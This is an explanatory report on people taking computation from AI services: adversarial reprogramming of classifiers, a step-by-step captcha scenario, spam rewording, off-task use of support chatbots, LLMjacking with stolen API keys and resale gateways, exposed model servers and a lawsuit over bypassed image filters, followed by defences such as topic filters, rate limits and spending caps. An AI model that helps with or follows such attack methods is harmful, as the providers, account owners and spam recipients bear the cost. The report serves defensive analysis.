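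## Using a hosted model for an attacker's own work

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues gave an example of how a criminal might profit from a hijacked network. The criminal wants to open many accounts for sending spam, but the sign-up page shows a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. To solve the captchas, the criminal hijacks a classifier that a separate photo service runs to label its users' pictures.

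### Solving captchas with a photo classifier

The scenario takes up one sentence of the paper, and the researchers did not try it. If each captcha showed a single distorted digit, it could work like this:

1. The attacker's software opens the sign-up page and saves the captcha.
2. It places the captcha inside an adversarial program, the learned frame described earlier, and uploads the picture to the photo service.
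3. The service's classifier labels the picture "white shark".
4. The attacker's software finds "white shark" in its lookup table, where it stands for 3, and types a 3 into the sign-up page.

The first and last steps need only ordinary automation. The second step needs a frame. Finding one requires a set of captchas with known answers and, for the best results, the classifier's weights. The third step works only if the service shows users the labels.

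The photo service pays for running the classifier, but it is unlikely to be blamed for the spam accounts, because the attacker's own computer submits the answers and the sign-up site has no contact with the photo service.

Real captchas usually contain several characters or pictures. The reprogrammed Inception V3 read 97.5% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, so it would get all five digits of a five-digit captcha right about 88% of the time. It classified 69% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, so it would get five of those right only 16% of the time. Captchas are deliberately hard to read, so an attacker's success rate may be closer to 16%. Even that could be enough for an attacker who can request another captcha after each failure.

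The scenario's main weakness is that the attacker hardly needs the photo service. Elsayed and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the classifier's weights, and anyone with the weights can run the classifier themselves. Inception V3 runs on an ordinary laptop. Using the photo service's copy would save a little electricity but require an upload for every captcha.

An attacker without the weights would gain the use of a model they can't run themselves, but they would have to find the frame by trial and error, which would take a great many uploads. They would also need captchas with known answers, which they could use to train a small classifier of their own instead.

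Besides stealing computing power, Elsayed and colleagues warned, an attacker could make a provider's system do work that violates the provider's ethical rules, for example by turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots. Renting the model wouldn't help this attacker, because the provider refuses such work even from paying customers.

### Getting spam past a filter

Spammers also have to get their messages past recipients' spam filters, and a hosted language model could in principle help. The following example is illustrative.

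The attacker starts with a collection of candidate messages. The attacker's software sends each one to the model, asks it to score how likely a filter is to block the message, and keeps the messages with the lowest scores. The software also asks the model to reword messages and adds the new versions to the collection. The attacker's own computers store the messages and send the mail, so the model only reads and writes text.

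Neither version involves reprogramming, because a general-purpose language model rates and rewrites texts for any customer. The rating is also only a guess, since the model has no access to the rules of the filter that will screen the messages. If the hosted model were that filter, its ratings would be exact, but it would be doing its normal job, and the attacker would be probing it for weaknesses rather than stealing computation.

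Writing ten thousand messages of 200 tokens each, or two million tokens in total, would cost about $20 at the price of $10 per million tokens assumed earlier. Rating them would probably cost less, because the model writes only a score for each message and providers usually charge less for text that a model reads than for text it writes. Who pays depends on how the attacker gets access to the model.

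| Access to the model | What the attacker needs | Who pays | Whose account appears in the provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | A means of payment | The attacker | The attacker's, possibly under a false name |
| Chatbot on a company's website | A web browser | The company | The company's |
| Stolen credentials | A theft, or a purchase from a thief | The owner of the credentials | The owner's |
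| Downloaded model | A sufficiently powerful computer | The attacker | None |

A spammer who steals credentials for a hosted model commits a second crime, and avoiding the provider's attention is a better reason to do so than saving $20. A provider that notices the spam can close the account and may be able to identify its holder. If the credentials are stolen, suspicion falls on their owner, who then has to explain requests they never made. Recipients of the spam can't see whose account was used, because the messages come from the attacker's mail servers.

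An attacker who downloads a model also avoids the provider's monitoring, and rewording a short message doesn't require one of the largest models. Techzine reports that Google's threat analysts found a group linked to China, UNC6508, running openly available models on computers it had broken into so that commercial providers couldn't monitor it.

### Support chatbots that write code

Many companies have put a language model on their website to answer customers' questions. They usually tell it in the system prompt to discuss only their products. But the model is often a general-purpose one that can also write programs, and visitors sometimes get it to write programs for them, which the company pays for.

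Google's threat analysts confirm that this happens. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* quotes them describing "the manipulation of customer support chatbots to conduct unauthorized tasks like code generation" as "low-level resource theft". The quoted passage does not include a figure for the losses.

Each visitor probably costs the company little. A program of 5,000 tokens costs about five cents at the price assumed above, so a visitor would have to obtain 2,000 such programs to cost the company $100. Automated requests could raise the bill, but a support chatbot is an inconvenient source of computing because the company chooses the model, limits the length of its answers, and adds its own instructions to every request.

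Of the uses Google describes, this is the closest to adversarial reprogramming. The visitor leaves the weights unchanged, uses the same interface as everybody else and gets the model to do a job its operator didn't offer. As with the web servers in the Notre Dame experiment, nobody breaks in, and the use isn't always clearly wrongful. Someone who asks a shoe shop's chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may not know that the shop objects, though anyone who deliberately works around the chatbot's instructions does.

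### Stealing access to a model

In the larger thefts, attackers use a customer's API key instead of going through the chatbot. Software normally reaches a hosted model through an API, an interface for requests from other programs. The API key is a long password sent with each request to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can send requests, and as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains, the provider treats these as ordinary use and charges the customer.

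The cloud security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in May 2024. Sysdig defines it as the unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, APIs or exposed endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests). The name follows "cryptojacking", in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Off-task use, such as having a support chatbot write code, is wrongful because the visitor is allowed to use the chatbot but not for that task. In LLMjacking, the wrong is using the account without permission, through a stolen key, usually for a task that the model performs for paying customers every day. The model works as its developers intended, so the thief doesn't need adversarial programs, planted tasks or unusual prompts. In May 2024, CyberTalk's *LLM cyber threats loom large* similarly contrasted LLMjacking, then new, with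 the prompt abuse and data manipulation that had dominated earlier discussions.

At first, thieves used models that the victims had already activated, but by the summer of 2024 they were activating models themselves. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service on 11 July 2024 alone. It estimated that a victim could be charged more than $100,000 a day if the thief used an expensive model such as Claude 3 Opus.

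Thieves have also changed how they use the access. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said that in about 24 months thieves had gone from doing college homework to selling access to others, and then to creating tools for cyberattacks.

### How resale works

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report published on 2 November with the security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, describes a trade with specialised roles. Some groups break into companies' cloud accounts. Others run what the report calls LLM Mixers, which collect stolen access from many victims and sell it by subscription. A request passes through such a service in four steps:

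1. A subscriber sends a question to the reseller's gateway, a server that passes requests on.
2. The gateway records the subscriber's usage, attaches a stolen key and forwards the question to the provider.
3. The provider runs the model and returns the answer through the gateway.
4. The provider adds the cost to the bill of the key's owner.

According to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, the subscriber gets the answer, the reseller keeps the subscription fee and the victim pays for the usage.

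One of these services, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. It claims to offer the most advanced models, and a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts think Jet Night can profit at this price only by using stolen keys. The service has also announced several outages, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

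Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the same argument about the resellers it calls transfer stations. They can't profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, so many use stolen credentials. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that another marketplace, silver.inc, sells access at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

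Stolen access is therefore cheaper for subscribers than renting. Jet Night saves them between $40 and $190 a month, but the service is frequently interrupted and the reseller can read everything that passes through the gateway. Downloading a model avoids both problems, but the subscribers are paying for models that are not available for download or are too large for their own computers. The gateways also hide where requests come from, which helps subscribers whose own accounts the provider would close. Unit 42 adds that rival states can use transfer stations to reach leading models and train their own on the answers, at a fraction of the normal cost of development.

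Demand seems to have grown quickly. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* reports that the average price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 on the underground forums that Google monitors. According to Infor.pl, Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said at a briefing in Warsaw that personal accounts sell for little on such forums and company accounts for much more. He also said that Google had seen only a few cases of LLMjacking at the start of the year, but that "a real ecosystem" was now emerging.

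### The size of the bills

In 2026, Mandiant investigated LLMjacking at finance, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. According to passages of its report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, the fraudulent charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total before the thieves lost access. Investigators found these charges on victims' accounts, whereas Sysdig's 2024 figure was an estimate of what an attack could cost.

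In the most detailed case, a thief who supplied keys to the service Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, about 17 per second, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs.

If these calls caused the entire bill, each cost about $2. At $10 per million tokens, $2 pays for 200,000 tokens, so subscribers were probably using more expensive models, sending very long inputs, or both. Programming agents would explain long inputs, because their software resends much of the session with each request.

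The thieves earned far less than the victim lost. The victim's bill of nearly $1 million, for less than eight hours of use, equals the monthly fees of about 16,000 Jet Night subscribers. A reseller who pays nothing for tokens has no reason to use fewer of them, so the bill is a poor measure of what the stolen computation was worth to anyone.

Google's analysts contrast this with cryptojacking, which uses up a victim's resources gradually. A cryptocurrency miner is limited by the number of machines it runs on, but a hosted model already runs on the provider's large pool of machines, so a thief can send thousands of requests at once, up to the provider's limit for the account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. In the Jet Night case, spending at a steady rate would have taken around 50 minutes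 to reach $100,000.

Companies that don't use AI can also be victims. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders switched on AI services that had been off in the victim's cloud account. UNC6993, a group that Google tracks, obtained keys, tried to create more and enable further services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges.

Intruders most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. Others found API keys in public code or used model servers that anyone could reach. After breaking in, one attacker turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials by exploiting a flaw in the software that routes requests to models. These are all familiar cloud security problems that don't depend on how a neural network works.

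CrowdStrike, another security company, describes a similar case from May 2026. An intruder gained access to a victim's cloud account, obtained the permissions needed to use its AI models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's limits slowed the requests down. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers, because they varied in length and used several models. This independently supports Google's account of the resale trade, although the reseller's involvement is an inference from the pattern of requests.

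CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from cost harvesting, in which the attacker generates AI activity to raise the victim's bill. This attacker has no use for the answers and isn't stealing computation in any meaningful sense. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since a reseller's wasteful use can raise the bill by the same amount.

These figures come from security companies that investigate such incidents and sell protection against them. A company is more likely to call in investigators after a $1 million bill than after a $500 one, so the published cases are probably much worse than the typical one. They show how large a single theft can become but can't be used to estimate the total. Morin points out that a thief who uses few tokens may go unnoticed, while one using two billion a day might cause a visible spike. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $20,000 a day.

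### Exposed servers and stolen hardware

Some organisations run downloaded models on their own servers, often with a program called Ollama. If the operator connects such a server to the internet without requiring a password, anyone who finds it can use the model. The operator pays for this unauthorised use through hardware and electricity costs rather than token charges.

In June 2026, Sysdig described attackers who used an exposed Ollama server to power an automated attack tool. IT Brew reports that the attackers were still testing the tool and that Sysdig did not see them use it against anyone else.

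In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security used honeypots, decoys that attract and record attackers, to measure interest in exposed servers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Some of the attackers were looking for model servers, and others for servers that connect models to tools and company data. Cohen and Fogel connect the campaign to a commercial marketplace. Their count measures how intensively attackers search for such servers, but not how many real servers the attackers used, because the targets were decoys.

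According to Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking*, Google found scripts that search for exposed Ollama servers and install a model of the attacker's choice on them. The victim then pays to run that model.

In a case that Google published in September 2026, an intruder went further. According to ITmedia, the intruder entered a company's cloud account with a credential that a developer had accidentally exposed. They enabled Google's AI services, started large computers with Nvidia graphics processors, requested a higher limit on the number of processors, and set up software for running AI agents. They also used the company's data in this system, and the company paid for everything.

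This is the most literal case of running one's own program on someone else's AI hardware, and the network did not have to compute anything unusual. An intruder who controls the server can install whatever model or ordinary software suits the job, which would take less work and give better results than adapting the network already there to a task it wasn't built for.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Attackers can also use stolen access to produce material that a provider forbids. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it could not yet name. It accused them of running or using a service that relied on API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers to access Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models. The service allegedly let users create images that Microsoft's safety filters were supposed to block. In February 2025, Microsoft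 named four of the defendants and said that the forbidden images included sexual pictures of celebrities.

The case combines the two kinds of misuse, because the defendants allegedly had no right to the accounts and used them for work that the operator refuses to do. It comes closer than the captcha scenario to the danger that Elsayed and colleagues called major, the use of a provider's system to break the provider's own rules. Because the keys were stolen, the records pointed to innocent customers. The image model was still making pictures from descriptions, as its developers intended, and the misuse lay in the choice of pictures.

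### Why thieves have not needed reprogramming

Every case of LLMjacking described above began with stolen credentials or an unprotected server, and visitors to support chatbots only had to type a request. None of these cases involved an adversarial program or a task planted through training data. All the successful demonstrations of those two attacks in the earlier sections were experiments by researchers.

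Reprogrammed classifiers could be missing from these incident reports because investigators usually start from an unexpected bill or a suspicious login, and an attacker who uploads odd pictures to a free photo service causes neither. But an attack that never shows up on a bill probably used little computing.

Stealing keys also makes economic sense. A reprogrammed classifier only assigns labels, while a stolen key gives access to a model that can write code, translate, and read images, along with the hardware to run it. The attacker can use that access immediately and sell it to thousands of people with different needs, since each subscriber types what they want. In 2018, when hosted models mostly did one job each, someone who wanted a different job done would have had to change what the model computed. Providers now sell models that accept almost any task, so an attacker only needs to steal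 access.

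## Detecting and limiting unwanted computation

An operator could try to filter out requests that would start an unwanted computation. If the model is universal, no filter can do this without mistakes, because no general method can predict what every program will do. This limit is less severe than it sounds, and some defences, such as spending caps, don't require judging requests.

### Rice's theorem

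Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts, stopping if H predicts that D will run forever and running forever if H predicts that D will stop. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to other questions about behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

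No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send spam. Given any program M, one can write a new program that runs M with all its output suppressed and sends a spam message if and only if M stops. A perfect detector of spamming programs would therefore also reveal whether M stops, which Turing showed that no program can determine for every M.

The same holds for the inputs of a universal language model. In the Lag system that Gemini simulated, the starting string contains the user's program, so no filter can correctly predict for every starting string whether the run will halt.

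Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider filters on the output of a model that can produce any finite text, where an operator forbids some set of texts. A perfect filter is a program that decides whether any given text is in that set. If no such program exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be corrected with a list of exceptions. In that case, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

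### Why the limit is weaker than it sounds

A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use and any small number δ, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. This filter passes only the permitted texts on a finite list that covers nearly everything the model will produce. The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate, although no general method can compile such lists for every case.

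Attackers don't follow the usual pattern of use. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

α · σ · λ,

however well the filter works for everyone else. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attempt to get a free program worth five cents in tokens, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The loss is then only $5 for every million uses.

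Real runs are also limited in length. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does with no limit on its running time, but anyone can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps by running it that long. A hosted model stops when it reaches its token limit, so the operator can let it finish and check the answer before sending it.

A filter may also refuse whatever it can't judge, but then it refuses harmless requests too. Amer and colleagues warn that refusing isn't automatically safe, because a blocked answer might have contained a warning that somebody needed. That risk is small for a shoe shop's chatbot.

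With agents, the operator can monitor actions instead of predicting them. If an agent must never delete files, software can check each command before it runs and block any deletion. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if the harmful actions form a definite list and the monitor checks every action and can stop it. This doesn't help when the harm is in text that the model delivers to someone, because the monitor then has to determine whether the text is harmful.

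Operators of narrow services usually check whether a request fits the service's purpose. This is simpler than predicting what a program will do, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it. It is still difficult because purposes have vague boundaries and filters misclassify some requests.

### Narrower inputs and outputs

A photo service can return only the most probable label instead of a score for every label. This withholds the scores that SnatchML and the extra layer of He and colleagues rely on. It doesn't stop the original reprogramming attack, because that attack's lookup table needs only the top label. Training the network to resist altered pictures barely hindered that attack either.

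Offering fewer labels limits how much an attacker can learn from each answer. One label out of 1,000 conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while one out of four conveys at most 2 bits. Having fewer labels also makes the service less useful to its real customers.

A shop with a text chatbot could replace the open chat box with a menu of questions and a field for an order number, and reply with fixed answers. Visitors could then no longer get a program from it.

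### Checking that a request is on topic

Many operators rely on the system prompt to keep a model on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 20 openly available models. They gave each model 21 narrow roles in turn and asked it questions that suited the role and exam questions on unrelated subjects. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of the unrelated questions. When the researchers rewrote these questions to look as if they belonged to the role, the failure rate rose to 70.72%.

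Models that refused more of the disguised questions also tended to refuse more suitable ones. In English, Qwen-3 235B refused about 1% of suitable questions but only 29% of disguised ones. Mistral 24B refused 27% of suitable questions and 76% of disguised ones. Adding a prompt that points the model back to its policy improved the results, by 41% for Llama-3.3 70B. Newer models may do better, and the tests used exam questions, which differ from the requests that someone stealing computation would send.

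#### Training the model to refuse

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, trained a small Mistral model to accept language tasks, such as summarising, and reject mathematics and "program execution". Program execution means working out the result of a described function, which is close to the unwanted computation discussed here. The table shows the percentage of requests the model rejected with each method.

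| Method | Permitted tasks (wrongly rejected) | Mathematics and program execution | Other unwanted tasks, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |

Preference training shows the model a good and a bad answer to each request. Circuit breakers change the model's internal numbers for unwanted requests so that it can't continue as it normally would. A probe is a small separate classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input.

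Training made the model reject nearly all program execution, which the system prompt alone did not do. Unfamiliar kinds of request were harder to catch. The probe caught most of them but also rejected almost a fifth of the permitted tasks. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked much better when the training examples included many different kinds of unwanted request.

#### Separate classifiers

An operator who rents a model usually can't retrain it, but can use a classifier to screen requests before they reach it. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built two such classifiers for Singapore's government technology agency. Each takes the system prompt and the user's request and estimates the probability that the request is off topic. The service refuses requests whose probability is above a threshold the operator chooses.

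GPT-4o wrote the training examples, so the classifiers needed no data from real users. On 17,201 further examples written by GPT-4o, the better classifier caught 99% of the off-topic requests, and 99% of the requests it flagged were off topic. Each check took about 0.03 seconds. A simpler method, which measured how similar the request was to the system prompt, caught only 42% of the off-topic requests.

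Even a 1% false alarm rate matters if off-topic requests are rare. Half the requests in the test set were off topic, but if only 100 of 10,000 real requests were, the classifier would catch 99 of them and wrongly refuse about 99 of the other 9,900. About half of all refusals would then be mistakes.

Real questions also seem much harder to filter than synthetic ones. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested off-topic filters for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about managing cash. Their test set contained 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic queries, mostly or entirely drawn from real use and labelled by people. They report accuracy and macro F1, which averages the scores for the two classes so that a filter can't do well by ignoring the smaller one.

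| Filter | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B, trained for the task | 76% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3 1B, untrained | 77% | 0.44 |
| No filter (calculated) | 77% | 0.44 |

The untrained model scored the same as a filter that lets every query through, and GPT-5.2 did little better. Based on its two scores, the trained filter must have caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones.

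If every off-topic query had cost the bank five cents, this filter would have saved about $1.10 and turned away 24 legitimate users, so stolen computing alone doesn't justify it. A bank has better reasons to keep a chatbot on topic, such as avoiding unauthorised financial advice. Clearer violations are easier to catch. On real queries to another JPMorgan service, a similar filter detected attempts to override the model's instructions with 95% accuracy.

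#### Checking the answer as well

Filters can also examine the model's answer. A railway engineering assistant described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares each question with the passages it retrieves from its documents and rejects the question if their average similarity is below 0.3. A second check, run after the model answers, uses a threshold of 0.5.

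*Poly-Guard* (2025) gives some evidence that a guardrail works better when it checks the answer as well as the request. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 40% to 47% of requests that broke three sets of financial rules, but also flagged 9% to 16% of permitted requests. When it checked the answers too, it caught slightly more violations, and false alarms fell to between 4% and 6%. These tests concerned financial rules rather than topics.

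How often false alarms occur depends heavily on the filter. In *COGNIT-Guard*'s (2026) own test of compliance rules, a general model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless requests, while the paper's specialised filter flagged one. Filters also cause delays. Those in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which screen for harmful requests, took 0.04 to 3.7 seconds per check.

### Limits on length and rate

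Limits on response length and request rate work without the need to judge each request's topic. Suppose a shoe shop's support chatbot writes at most 500 tokens per answer and allows each visitor ten requests a minute. A visitor who used it all day could obtain 7.2 million tokens, worth $72 at $10 per million. A limit of 100 requests a day would reduce that to 50,000 tokens, worth 50 cents, and few customers would notice the limit.

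Daily upload limits also hinder attackers who look for an adversarial program by trial and error. At 100 uploads a day, a search that needed 100,000 would take almost three years. The limits don't affect an attacker who already knows the weights and can search on their own computer.

### Patterns across requests

Some attacks are easier to recognise across many requests than in any single one. An operator can look for an adversarial program by checking for elements that recur in one customer's uploads. The answers may also look odd. The square-counting attack used only ten of the classifier's 1,000 labels, all fish or birds. Running the universal Lag system on Gemini would be even easier to spot, because every request contains the same 2,027 rules.

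The comparison can produce false alarms, because photographs with the same logo or from the same camera also share elements. It is of little use against a visitor who occasionally asks a chatbot for a program in ordinary words.

A company's account may have been hijacked if its use suddenly increases or if someone logs in from a place where the company has no staff. Allan Juma of the security firm ESET told ITWeb that a South African company, for example, should investigate immediately if someone suddenly uses its account from Cambodia.

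### Protecting accounts

A chatbot's scope checks don't apply to requests a thief sends with a stolen API key. The defences are the usual ones for cloud accounts. Juma recommends short-lived credentials, which stop working soon after they leak, and multi-factor authentication for administrators, which requires more than a password. He also recommends least privilege, meaning each credential permits only what it is needed for. For instance, a chatbot's key should let it send requests to one model but not start new computers.

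Least privilege can also keep intruders from switching on unused AI services, as they did in several of Mandiant's cases. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant advises companies to start by watching for changes to their AI accounts and services.

Google also recommends budget alerts, which only notify someone of the spending, and spending caps, which stop it. In the Jet Night case, the thief spent roughly $125,000 an hour, so a cap of $1,000 a day would have taken effect after about 30 seconds. An alert read the next morning would have come too late. A cap can also shut down the company's own service on a busy day, so the company has to set it well above normal use, but even a generous cap would have prevented most of the losses in the worst cases.

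### Checking the model file

A record of a model's origin lists who trained it, on what data, and who has changed it since. A digital signature lets a user confirm that the file is the one the publisher signed. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and encrypts it with a secret key. The user decrypts that fingerprint with the publisher's public key and compares it with one computed from the file they received. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the fingerprints differ.

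A signature protects against tampering on the way to the user, but it doesn't show what the weights do. It is just as valid if the publisher hid a function in the model before signing it, or if poisoned training data added a task without the publisher's knowledge.

Inspecting the weights could in principle reveal such functions, but evidence for this is limited. In the Alan Turing Institute's experiments, Astra did about as well as guessing when an adapter's harmful behaviour depended on a keyword.

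A limited context window allows only finitely many inputs, so Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle to detecting unwanted computation, but there are still far too many inputs to test. Amer and colleagues point out that people can still prove properties of a particular system, as they have for an operating-system kernel. But the kernel's developers wrote it in a form that people can analyse, and a trained language model is much harder to analyse.

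Each defence covers only some of the ways in which outsiders get computation from a model.

| Defence | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer outputs, fixed forms | Hijacking that needs output scores, free-form requests | Reprogramming that needs only the top label |
| Scope checks | Plain off-task requests | Many disguised requests, use of stolen keys |
| Length and rate limits | Bulk use, searches by trial and error | Small-scale use |
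| Comparing requests | Adversarial programs, long repeated prompts | Occasional requests in ordinary language |
| Short-lived credentials, least privilege | Use of leaked keys, activation of new services | Off-task use of a public chatbot |
| Spending caps | Large bills | Thefts below the cap, use of a company's own exposed servers |
| Filtering training data | Tasks planted with poisoned examples | Hijacking without poisoned data, attacks through the input |
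| Signatures, records of origin | Changes made after signing | Functions hidden before signing |
| Inspecting weights | Large or irregular added circuits | Hidden behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, attacks through the input |

### Giving a component no more power than it needs

Researchers in language-theoretic security, a field closely connected with weird machines, would rather remove unwanted computing power than detect its use. They argue that a component should accept only inputs simple enough for it to check completely, and should have no more computational power than its job requires. If a service accepts a ten-digit order number, a finite automaton can check each input in ten steps and gives an attacker nothing to program.

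Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* explains that programs become harder to analyze when designers allow a language to be universal. In a deliberately limited language, it may be easy to prove that every program stops, uses a bounded amount of memory, or behaves the same as another program. Rice's theorem rules out general methods for such proofs in a universal language.

Designers of neural networks have to consider which other tasks a network could perform, not only whether it is universal (able to run every program). Elsayed and colleagues made Inception V3 count squares and read digits, even though it isn't universal. A linear model resists reprogramming, but it is too simple to recognise most photographs.

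Language models violate the principle to an extreme degree, because they take instructions and data through the same channel. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares them with the American telephone network of the 1960s, in which callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone, because the network sent its commands along the same lines as the voices. AT&T solved the problem by moving the commands to a separate channel. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, which is useful in large part because its input changes its behaviour.

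The main reply to the least-power argument is that customers pay for a general model because it can do work its developers never anticipated. Chua and colleagues note that "off topic" means little for a service that people can use to chat about anything. The operator can still limit spending and tool permissions, but restricting what the model can compute would remove the product's main advantage.

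The argument is much stronger for narrow services. A shoe shop could train a small classifier to sort customers' questions into 50 topics and send a prepared answer to each. Visitors would get one of those 50 answers whatever they typed, so they could not use the service to write programs. Such a classifier also takes little compute to run. One that Chua and colleagues built has about 33 million weights, while gpt-oss-120b uses 5 billion for each token. Someone could still try to reprogram the classifier, but they would gain only a choice between 50 answers from a model small enough to run on a laptop.

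However, the classifier can't handle a question that nobody prepared for, or a customer who describes a complicated problem over several messages. The shop could pass these questions to an employee, or to a general model with a low daily limit. The small classifier is probably the better choice if nearly all questions fit the prepared topics. If many don't, the shop may lose more from unanswered questions than it would lose to visitors who ask for free code.
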